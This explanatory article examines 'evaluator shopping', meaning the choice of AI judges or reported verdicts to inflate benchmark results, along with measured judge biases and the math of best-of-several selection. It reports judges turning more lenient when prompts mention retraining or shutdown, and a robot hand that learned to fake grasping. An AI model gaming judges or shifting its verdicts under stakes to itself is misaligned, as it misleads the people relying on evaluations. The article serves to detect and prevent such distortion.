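# Evaluator shopping: how choosing the AI judge distorts an evaluation, and how to prevent it

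## What evaluator shopping is and who gets to choose the judge

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as summarizing a report, have no answer key that a simple program could check against. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, list model alignment, leaderboards and quality control as uses where these verdicts now matter. Judges differ, and somebody has to pick one. Evaluator shopping means choosing a judge, or which judge's verdict to report, because one expects or knows it to be favorable.

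A developer who wants to publish a system's rank among its rivals can send the same answers to five judges, look at the five rankings and choose which one to publish. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) compared five judges and published all five rankings. They used 4,000 "battles" among nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user puts a request to two anonymous systems and votes for the better response. Five judge models (three from Anthropic, one from OpenAI, one from Google) then judged the same responses, which cost about $157. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, the two judges closest to the human voters each ordered 2 differently from the voters, two more each ordered 6 differently, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently. The voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while two of Anthropic's judges put it fourth, so anyone selling it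 would have had good reason to publish one of those two rankings.

### How a judge turns answers into a result

In a short prompt, Han and Kim told each judge to act as an impartial evaluator and showed it the user's request and the two responses, without the systems' names. The judge had to decide which response served the request better, justify its verdict in at most three sentences, and end with a line reading A, B or tie. Han and Kim gave each battle to the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted it as a tie unless both verdicts picked the same system.

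Each of these details can change a verdict, so "the judge" in practice means a model with its version, prompt, settings and the rule for reading its output. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies the habits of wargame umpires to AI grading, warns that "We used a strong judge AI" is not a specification.

An AI judge either grades a single answer, which is called direct assessment, or picks the better of two, which is called pairwise comparison. *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool that lets the user choose the judge, offers both modes. *Eigen-Agent* (2025), a system for scientific reasoning, was graded by direct assessment on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the final answer from each response and judged whether it matched the reference.

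The judge a shopper needs depends on whether it scores systems directly or compares them. A lenient judge raises every direct score it gives, which helps a developer whose rivals were scored by a stricter judge. Leniency doesn't help in a comparison, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the shopper needs a judge that favors one particular system. In *ShoppingComp* (2025), a test of AI shopping assistants, the choice of judge changed GPT-5's score by up to 13 points but didn't change the ranking of the three systems compared. GPT-5 scored 49% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, 37% with DeepSeek-v3.2 and 50% with GPT-5 itself.

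Some tools mix the modes. JudgeArena, the software that Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe, asks the judge to score both answers from 0 to 10 and converts the gap into a probability that answer B is better:

P(B better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 8 for B and 5 for A give about 0.71.

Four measures turn piles of verdicts into results, or compare one judge's results with another's.

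- Win rate: the share of comparisons that a system wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Many benchmarks pit every system against one fixed baseline model, which is a choice in its own right; *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tries 22 models in that role.
- Bradley–Terry ranking: a method that gives each system a strength s, such that system i beats system j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j), and picks the strengths that best fit the recorded wins. Strengths of 3 and 1 imply a 75% chance for the stronger system. The method can rank systems that never met.
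- Kendall's tau: agreement between two rankings. Take the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by all pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones −1.
- Cohen's kappa: agreement between two graders on individual items, corrected for luck. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

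In Han and Kim's data, the judges' tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, and their kappa with the human votes ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. The kappas are low partly because each vote records one user's taste on one occasion. Lushtaku and colleagues relabeled 200 items by hand and reached a kappa of only 0.2 themselves. A judge can also disagree with voters on many single items and still rank systems much as they do, provided its disagreements don't favor any one system. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, had a kappa of only 0.30 but a tau of 0.89.

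### Shopping, fitting, catering and honest disagreement

Evaluator shopping means seeking a better verdict on the same answers by changing the judge. A developer can do this before judging, by picking a judge with a record of favorable verdicts, or afterwards, by reporting the best of several verdicts.

Developers who know which judge will grade a system can fit the system to it, changing the system until that judge scores it higher, whether or not it has improved. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this happens in search. Developers use the judging model in their search systems to reorder results, and human assessors confirm that the results get better. But once most systems contain the judge's signal, the leaderboard starts to rank them by how closely they agree with the judge. In the extreme case, a benchmark defines the relevant documents as the top 20 returned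 by BM25, a classic keyword method, so BM25 gets a perfect score.

A system can become fitted to its judge without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robotic hand, trained on human approval, that learned to look as if it were grasping an object. The paper also lists deliberate cases, such as phones with software that raises performance during common benchmarks.

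Catering means making a judge more lenient so that more people choose it. A company that earns money whenever someone uses its judge has a reason to do this. The developer may then use the default judge in good faith and still receive an inflated verdict. Most of what we know about catering comes from credit rating agencies and auditors, not AI.

The distinction matters in practice because fixing one problem may not fix another. If a lottery assigns the judge after the answers are final, the developer can no longer shop for a judge, but a developer who knows the pool of judges can still tune a system to all of them.

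A judge's verdicts can also change between runs without anyone doing anything wrong. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran the same judge on the same two models' answers to 500 prompts, using the setting meant to minimize randomness. The overall score moved by about a point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21% of prompts. Three identical runs ranked the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th against the published results of 27 other models. A developer who ran the judge three times and reported only the seventh-place result would be evaluator shopping without changing judges. *Thumb on the scale* likewise found that, under one of its grading methods, switching to a different developer's judge changed only about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same judge did.

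Other disagreement comes from different standards. One judge may give more weight to correctness and another to presentation, and both can be defensible on borderline answers. So a gap between two judges shows only that someone could gain by choosing between them, not that anyone did. The size of that gap varies a great deal. When a second judge regraded the 128 judge-scored examples for each model in *JFinBench* (2026), a test built on Japanese financial certification exams, no model's overall score moved by more than 1.7 points and the ranking did not change. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that changing the judge often reordered the models when they were ranked on marketing ideas.

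### The points at which someone chooses

Most uses of AI judges fall into four situations, which differ mainly in whether anyone with an opposing interest is present when the judge is chosen.

| Situation | Who picks the judge | What they can know beforehand | Can an opponent object? | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark report | The benchmark's author sets a default; the developer reporting a score may replace it | Published comparisons of judges, plus private trial runs | Only after publication | Buyers, researchers, the press |
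| Reward model for training | The developer | Whatever it cares to measure | There is no opponent | The developer, then the system's users |
| Debate | The organizer, or in some designs a party | Anything from nothing to the judge's full record | Yes, if the rules allow it | Whoever needs the question answered |
| Outside assessment | The assessor, or a developer who hires one | The assessor's own tests of the judge | The assessed developer may, if it sees the method in time | Governments, customers, the public |

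Benchmark reports allow the most freedom to choose the judge. Many benchmarks come with a default judge, but no one has to use it. Yorke notes that the documentation of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark of difficult requests, lists one of Google's Gemini models as the official judge and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as an alternative. In JudgeArena, the judge is a command-line option, which helps people who study judges but also means that trying another one takes almost no effort.

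Reports of results on Humanity's Last Exam use different judges. *Eigen-Agent* used o3-mini with the exam's official grading prompt. *GLM-5* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its own model, names GPT-5.2 as the judge. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) used a DeepSeek model for the open-ended questions, and a human reader who checked its grading agreed on 120 of 124 answers. All three disclose their judge, and there is no sign of evaluator shopping in any of them. Agreement this high also leaves little to gain from shopping when the judge has a reference answer. Still, a reader who compares scores from different reports is comparing judges as well as systems.

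A developer can look for a judge that favors its system without running any trials, because *JuStRank* (2024) tests how well judges rank systems and examines their biases toward particular ones. The usual practice seems to be less calculated. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, observe that researchers typically choose the judge's model, prompt and rating scale intuitively. They also cite a survey of research on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies using an AI judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. Choosing intuitively is not evaluator shopping, but it leaves no record that would let a reader tell the two apart.

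A reward model is a judge whose scores developers use to train a system, so training strengthens whatever the judge scores highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this kind of training for tasks whose answers no program can verify. A developer has less reason to shop for a flattering reward model, because training on one produces a worse product. The exception is a developer who trains on the judge that will later grade the public benchmark, and so fits the system to that judge.

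In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. An opponent can object to the choice of judge, but how much this helps depends on what the opponent knows about the judge, so experiments vary what the debaters know.

Outside assessment moves the choice of judge away from the developer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used its own evaluations to compare GLM-5.2, a later model in the GLM series, with American models. Such an assessor does not sell the model but may have its own interests, and a developer who hires an assessor is still indirectly choosing the judge. Disclosure helps in either case. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for evaluators to report whether they validated an automated grader against human graders, against another automated grader, or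 not at all.

### When choosing a judge is legitimate

Some judges are better than others at a given task, so a careful evaluator should look for a good one. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of culturally informed assistance in East and Southeast Asia, compared 11 candidate judges and all 165 possible three-judge panels with human labels. GPT-5 mini had the smallest average error of any single judge and came within one point of the human consensus 90% of the time. Panels added little, so the evaluators kept the single judge.

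Choosing a judge is legitimate, rather than shopping, if whoever chose it relied on evidence of its accuracy and did so before knowing the verdicts. A flatteringverdict doesn't settle whether shopping occurred. In *ShoppingComp*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human graders more often than DeepSeek-v3.2 did (75.6% against 68%) and also gave every system a higher score. A developer who chose Gemini for its accuracy would have legitimately scored about 12 points higher than with DeepSeek.

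Both halves of the question are necessary. A developer can choose a judge well in advance simply because it tends to favor the developer's own models. Evidence of accuracy gathered after the verdicts are in is weak, because the developer can usually find some measure on which the convenient judge wins. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that generates learning pages, compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model as judges for a training workload, using human ratings of 128 pages. With the current judging prompts, the newer version tracked the ratings better (a rank correlation of 0.741 against 0.716). With the preceding prompts, the older version had been slightly ahead, 0.687 to 0.672. The developers also picked the newer version because its scores for scientific correctness were much steadier. But with such small margins in the correlations, someone who already knew which judge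 gave more favorable scores could have justified choosing either.

A model's size or reputation isn't evidence of accuracy either. In Han and Kim's study, the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 matched human voters better than the two larger Anthropic models did. Voters can be wrong, so matching them better doesn't make its verdicts more correct. But someone who wants to predict voters should test the candidate judges on a small set of human-labeled examples rather than assume that the most capable model will do best.

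The same study shows that the timing condition is hard to meet, even for people with nothing to sell. Han and Kim preregistered a design with six judges and froze the prompt and analysis code before requesting any of the verdicts they would report. They then dropped the sixth judge after seeing results from the three Anthropic judges. They did so because they had not opened the extra hosting account it needed, and they disclosed the change and its timing so that readers can decide how much it matters.

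## Measuring how judges differ

A judge's profile records how its verdicts differ from those of other judges on the same answers. A shopper looking for a favorable judge and an evaluation designer trying to exclude one both use this profile, and they run the same tests to build it. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in October on Google's guidance for auditing AI judges, which lists most of the tendencies worth testing. Judges may favor longer answers, react to the order of the options, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and give higher scores to models related to them.

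The basic tool is a table with a row for each judge and a column for each system, in which every judge has scored the same answers. Each cell is a sum of parts:

score = overall average + judge offset + system quality + judge-system interaction + noise

The judge offset is how far a judge's row average lies above or below the overall average. The judge-system interaction is the extra favor that one judge shows to one system:

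interaction = cell − row average − column average + overall average

Repeating the run with the same judge shows how much of a cell's value is noise. "Quality" here means only the judges' average opinion, so a bias that all of them share won't show up in the table, and detecting it requires a human reference.

### Leniency

A judge's leniency can be measured as the average score it gives minus the average over all judges. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), in which 12 AI agents graded one another, reports the average score that each gave to its peers. Agents whose own answers scored well tended to grade more strictly (a correlation of −0.685). This may be partly because the best agent doesn't grade its own answers, so it grades a slightly weaker set than the others do. A cleaner test would have the judges grade a set of systems that includes none of them.

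When a judge marks answers right or wrong against a known solution, Vaugrante and Hagendorff define its leniency as the share of its errors that consist of passing a wrong answer. They had ten models grade Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam against the correct solutions. They tested each model with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Leniency was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt full of instructions and examples. Switching the model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points, while reasoning effort hardly affected it.

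These swings change a reported score by less than their size suggests. If a judge errs on a fraction e of the items, and a fraction L of those errors are false passes, it inflates the score by e × (2L − 1). At the average error rate of 3.5%, the long prompt inflates the score by about 0.2 points and the minimal prompt by about 2.2. Leniency can matter more where answers are hard to grade. On the 47 items that the judges disagreed on most, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

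On another 124 items, where the judges nearly all agreed, every error by Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass and every error by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a false fail. Gemini may be lenient toward all systems, or only toward answers from another Google model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff raise the second possibility, but their data can't settle it, because separating a judge offset from a judge-system interaction takes at least two systems. They also treated their judges' verdict as correct wherever at least 90% agreed, so a mistake shared by nearly all the judges would not be counted as an error.

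In a second task, they had judges rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and compared the ratings with the averages of 10 to 15 people. Each model tended to rate either too high or too low, and did so on both tasks. The choice of scale also affected the ratings. Judges that rated toxicity from −3 to 3 overrated it by an average of 0.31 points, after conversion to a scale of 1 to 7, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as a midpoint. In the most extreme case, changing the scale alone moved the average rating by 0.93 points.

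Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict can also make it more lenient. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three judges label 1,520 responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe under four prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. The other three each added a sentence warning that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

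The largest shift came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It labeled 33.1% of the responses unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions, a warning that should have made it stricter if anything. All three judges became more lenient toward these responses under all three warnings, by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points. For openly harmful responses, the shifts ranged from 5.3 points more lenient to 2.7 points stricter.

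Gupta and colleagues also report that 58 of 72 results shifted toward leniency or did not shift, and calculate that chance would almost never produce so many. That calculation overstates the evidence because it counts results with no shift as lenient. Some of those were almost inevitable. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had labeled no refusals unsafe under the neutral prompt, so it could not label fewer unsafe. The consistent drop on the ambiguous responses is better evidence of a shift toward leniency.

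Reading the judge's reasoning would not have exposed the effect. A keyword search of 4,560 DeepSeek-R1 reasoning chains found no mention of the consequences. Someone who writes the judge's prompt can therefore make the judge somewhat more lenient without changing the model, and a reader can detect this only by seeing the prompt or rerunning the judge with a neutral one.

### Self-preference

The obvious test of self-preference is to compare how often a judge picks its own answer with how often people pick that answer. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported in September that AI judges pick their own responses 70% more often than humans pick them. The 70% is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answer 40% of the time, that model would choose it 68% of the time as a judge with this bias.

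The comparison with voters rules out one innocent explanation, that the judge's own answers are better, at least as far as voters can tell. It doesn't show that the judge responds to authorship, because a judge that favors long answers with many headings, and also writes that way, would produce the same number. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers a more general version of this explanation. It found that judges rated text they could easily predict higher than human raters did, whether or not the judges had written it.

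Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the measured bias is plain bad grading. A model that fails a question often can't recognize a correct answer to it either, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by guessing. Their test separates guessing from favoritism:

1. Take the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own.
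2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference, and record the probability again.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Without that comparison, the 35.5% would look like strong self-preference. On news summaries, GPT-4 was 17.8 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for inferior summaries by others.

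Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies. Poor grading accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

The average understates the preference a shopper could find, because a shopper can pick a judge well above it. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B still had a preference of 23.3 points after the correction, and Qwen2.5-72B had 19.3. However, these figures apply only to questions on which the judge's own answer was inferior. If that happens on one question in ten, a 20-point preference adds about 2 points to the judge's own win rate. The correction may also remove too much. If the substitute answer comes from a model in the judge's family, the subtraction cancels any preference for that family along with the guessing.

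Earlier experiments with math, code and multiple-choice questions had already suggested that strong models mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are right. When strong models are wrong, they favor themselves more than weaker models do, and Roytburg and colleagues still see that trend after their correction. They also found that a proposed remedy, having the judge reason step by step before it votes, reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in several Qwen models.

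Other recent results also vary by task and model. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to meet instructions that a program can check, and found little or no self-preference. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), where models assessed the risk posed by merchants, the judges' biases ranged from −0.33 to +0.77 points, and GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet underrated themselves. A developer that picks its own model as the judge may therefore lower that model's score.

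### Family preference with quality held fixed

Judges may also favor models from the same developer. As with self-preference, this bias is hard to measure because a judge from a strong model family will often be right to pick that family's answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for the quality of the answers and still found family preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons between two answers allow a correction without a correct score for each answer.

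The experiment used four families of downloadable models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and 194 open-ended requests. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on every request, with the two answers shown in both orders, which made 194 requests × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own output. Support for a candidate was scored as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. P(j, c) is the average support that judge family j gave to candidate family c.

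The natural measure of bias is the gap between a judge's support for its own family and its average support for the other three, but this gap also depends on how strong the judge's own family is. The Qwen judge looks heavily biased because it gave Qwen 62.0% support and the others 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge looks perfectly fair, with a gap of −0.4 points. However, the whole panel rated Qwen the strongest family and Yi the weakest.

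The corrected measure keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge. It shows whether Qwen's answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Natural measure (points) | Corrected measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 6 | 3.4 |
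| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 6 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 | 7.6 |

Rounding explains the small mismatch in Llama's row. Qwen and Yi get the same lift from related judges, even though they looked like opposite cases. All four lifts are positive and statistically significant, and they average 6.7 points.

The algebra shows why this works. Let b be a candidate family's strength relative to the average family, and g the interaction between a judge and its own family. Each comparison hands out exactly one point between two candidates, so every judge gives 0.5 on average and no judge can be lenient toward everyone. A judge's support for its own family is then 0.5 + b + g. Strengths and interactions each sum to zero across the four families, so the judge's average support for the other three is 0.5 − (b + g)/3. Subtracting gives:

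natural measure = (4/3) × (b + g)

The other three judges give the same candidate 0.5 + b − g/3 on average, so:

corrected measure = (4/3) × g

The strength b cancels out. With direct scores, a judge can be lenient toward everyone, so the interaction formula at the start of this section also subtracts the judge's offset.

Holding the candidate fixed controls for its average quality, but a Qwen judge might still recognize real merits in Qwen's answers that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues tested this with 400 pairs that human researchers had labeled without knowing which model wrote what. The two annotators they retained agreed on 266. If real merits explained the same-family effect, adding the human verdict to the statistical model should have shrunk it. The effect stayed about the same (0.370 without the verdict, 0.382 with it), which corresponds to roughly 45% higher odds that a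 judge supports an answer from its own family. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48, so small differences in quality could still have gone unnoticed.

Familiarity may explain much of the lift. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, or word fragment, of a text. The judges gave tokens in answers from their own family an average probability of about 50% (using the geometric mean), against 25% for answers from other families. Controlling for this predictability shrinks the same-family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the favoritism, because good answers may be easier for a judge to predict. But measuring predictability requires no verdicts, so a shopper who can read the probabilities could use them to guess which of several judges will favor a system, and an auditor could use them as a warning.

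The choice of judges also changed who won. In 18.5% of pairings, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates produced a different outcome from a balanced panel, which had one judge from each family. Favoritism doesn't explain all of these differences. A Gemma judge on its own disagreed with the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because it tended to pick whichever answer came first.

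It is unclear how large the effect would be with other judges. Awuni and colleagues reran their analysis in 72 ways and always found a positive average lift, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, the headline figure falls from 6.7 to 3.7. They tested no commercial judges and no model family newer than Qwen 2.5. More recently, in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) asked models with different trained characters to score the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favored stories from their own model family.

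A system can also resemble a judge from a different family. Developers often train systems on text written by another company's model. If that model or a relative of it later acts as the judge, it may favor the system because their outputs are similar. Li and colleagues (2026) named this problem preference leakage, and Awuni and colleagues distinguish it from family preference because it arises from overlap between the judge and the source of the training data. The corrected measure should work here too, if we compare the support the system gets from the model that wrote its training data with the support it gets from other judges. But this requires knowing where the data came from. The developer knows, which gives it an advantage over an outside checker in choosing a judge.

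### Position

Researchers can test for position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often it names a different winner. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs overall, with rates of 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

A judge that is merely unsure reverses its verdict at most 50% of the time when the answers are swapped. If it picks the answer it favors with probability p each time, whatever the order, the chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at one half. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses its verdict with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. Gemma's rate fits a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time. For Llama and Qwen, the reversal rate alone isn't enough to distinguish uncertainty from a mild position bias.

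These are older, smaller models, and position bias seems to matter less in stronger judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found a position bias of at most 0.04, where zero means no bias.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders, and counting it as a tie if the verdict reverses, keeps an answer from gaining an advantage by being shown first, but it also discards information. The same-family lift was 21.1 points among the pairs judged consistently, compared with 6.7 across all pairs. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating the higher figure as the true one, because the consistent pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear far more often than others.

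The tie rule also lets a developer with a weak system benefit from choosing an unreliable judge, because the ties move every system's win rate toward 50%. Suppose the system wins only 30% of the pairs that a judge decides consistently. If the judge reverses itself on 78.8% of all pairs and those become ties, the system's win rate comes out at about 46%. This is a good reason to publish the reversal rate next to the win rate.

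### Length and style

You can test a judge for length or style bias by having it choose between two versions of an answer that say the same thing but differ in length or style. Of the biases Soumik tested, style had the largest effect, from 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the judge. The judges mostly favored answers in markdown, with headings and bullet points, over plain prose.

The judges disagreed about length. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer versions (0.24 to 0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All of them usually recognized when an answer had been cut off, picking the complete one 88% to 100% of the time, so the preference for longer versions isn't just a preference for complete answers.

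A judge that is neutral on average can still change its individual choices when the form of the answers changes. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o changed its choice in 36.6% of cases after they altered the length of the answers, and in 39.4% after they recast answers as comprehensive lists. This is compatible with Soumik's figure, which measures which way a judge leans on balance, because a reversal rate counts changes in both directions, including those that would have happened anyway. Such changes can be common: in Yorke's reruns, 21% of outcomes changed with nothing altered. A reversal rate therefore means little until one subtracts the rate for an unchanged rerun of the same judge.

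Style is also too broad a category for a good profile. *JudgeProfile* (2026) breaks it into attributes such as verbosity, humor, politeness, confidence and storytelling quality. A profile this detailed would help a developer whose system has a distinctive style by showing which judges reward that style.

### Which tendencies a shopper can rely on

A shopper can exploit a judge's tendency only if it persists from one evaluation to the next. The strongest evidence that judges have stable individual profiles comes from *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026), in which nine judges scored 120 items three times each. The judges barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several graders, was 0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judge was still consistent with itself, and a classifier given only the scores identified the judge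 77.1% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

In other experiments, judges agreed far more. Alpha was 0.97 for Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment ratings and 0.96 for their toxicity ratings. Akarajaradwong and Nutanong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave 15 Thai bar exam essays to three trained examiners and 26 AI judges. Two of the examiners disagreed with the third over how to apply the official grading rules. Of the AI judges, 22 scored in or near the range of the two examiners who agreed. Three of the leading models, tested more closely, had an alpha of 0.77 among themselves, compared with 0.36 for the human examiners.

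Part of the contrast arises because alpha measures disagreement relative to the spread of the scores. If sentences range from friendly to abusive, alpha is still almost perfect when judges differ by half a point, but if all the items are about equally good, the same difference sharply lowers it. Clear grading rules and model answers, which the bar exam judges had, also leave less room for personal standards. The choice of judge therefore matters most when the systems are close in quality and the criteria are loose. Even on the bar exam, though, an evaluator shopper could have chosen GPT-5.4 Nano, the one judge of the 26 that came close to the dissenting examiner's scores.

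Style and length preferences look the most exploitable because they are large and differ from judge to judge, and because developers know how their own systems write. Family preference is smaller but takes no research to exploit, since anyone can see which company made the judge. It ran in the same direction for all four families that Awuni and colleagues tested, though Garg's results suggest that a shopper shouldn't expect to gain much from it.

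A lenient judge helps a shopper only when the judge gives direct scores. A model's tendency to rate high or low carried over between tasks, but a longer prompt or a different scale can shift it so much that a shopper has to measure it with the exact prompt the evaluation will use. Self-preference varies too much between models for a shopper to assume it, but a developer can easily test for it. Position bias is little use to a shopper if the evaluation shows each pair in both orders, though it can still hide a weak system among ties.

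Profiles also go out of date. Nasser could tell GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.2 by their evaluations with 99.6% accuracy, so a profile of one version is poor evidence of how the next version will judge.

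## Calculating how far a choice of judge can move a result

A developer who has measured how judges differ can calculate how much choosing the judge could improve a system's result. The gain depends on whether the system has to reach a fixed score or beat a rival.

### Passing a mark and beating a rival

Take the parts of a score from the previous section. A system reaches a fixed mark, such as an average of 8 out of 10, if

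overall average + system quality + judge offset + judge-system interaction + noise ≥ mark

Changing the judge changes the offset, which is the judge's leniency toward all systems, and the interaction, which is its extra leniency toward a particular system. The developer gains from more of either kind of leniency toward its own system.

To beat a rival that the same judge scores, the system needs a positive lead:

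lead = (system's quality − rival's quality) + (system's interaction − rival's interaction) + noise

The judge offset is part of both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, unless different judges scored the two systems. To shift the difference with a single judge, the developer needs one that favors the system or disfavors the rival.

Suppose the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) across judges is o for offsets and g for interactions. If a judge's favor toward one system is unrelated to its favor toward the other, the choice of judge moves a score by about √(o² + g²) and a lead by about √2 × g. With o = 0.6 and g = 0.3, a score moves by about 0.67 points and a lead by about 0.42.

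In *ShoppingComp*, changing the judge moved the scores but not the ranking, and the effect was almost entirely an offset. If the pass mark were 45%, all three systems would pass with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 as the judge and fail with DeepSeek-v3.2. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was 3.6 to 4.6 points higher than GPT-5's under every judge.

### The best of several judges

Now suppose a developer tries K judges and reports the highest score. Call the standard deviation of one judge's score s, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two judges. We can then write each judge's score for the system as

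score of judge j = average + s × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × E_j)

Z stands for whatever the judges have in common, such as a shared liking for confident answers, and E_j for what is peculiar to judge j. Both are standard normal draws, meaning random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Picking the best judge picks the largest E_j, but Z is the same whichever judge the developer picks. So

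expected gain = s × √(1 − ρ) × e(K)

where e(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. Statisticians often approximate e(K) by √(2 ln K), which overstates it badly when K is small.

| Judges tried (K) | e(K) | √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few judges. Going from one judge to five adds 1.16 standard deviations, and going from five to ten adds only another 0.38. Limiting developers to a handful of approved judges therefore does little to stop shopping if those judges differ a lot.

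It is easy to apply the correlation term twice. The standard deviation of several judges' scores for one system already estimates s × √(1 − ρ), because whatever the judges share moves all the scores together and doesn't add to their spread. That figure only needs to be multiplied by e(K). The separate correction for correlation is needed when s comes from another source, such as how much one judge's scores vary across comparable evaluations.

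*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) applies the same mathematics to developers who privately test several versions of a system and publish the best. Depending on how similar the versions are, 27 of them need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Two of the paper's warnings also apply to judges.

The correlation between judges should be measured on the score that decides the result. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 for the composite score, which gave a small, noisy benchmark as much weight as a large one. The expected gain at ρ = 0.46 is more than twice the gain at ρ = 0.90. An average correlation can also mislead. If a pool has nine nearly identical judges and one that scores very differently, its average correlation is high, but the shopper still has a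 real second chance at a favorable result.

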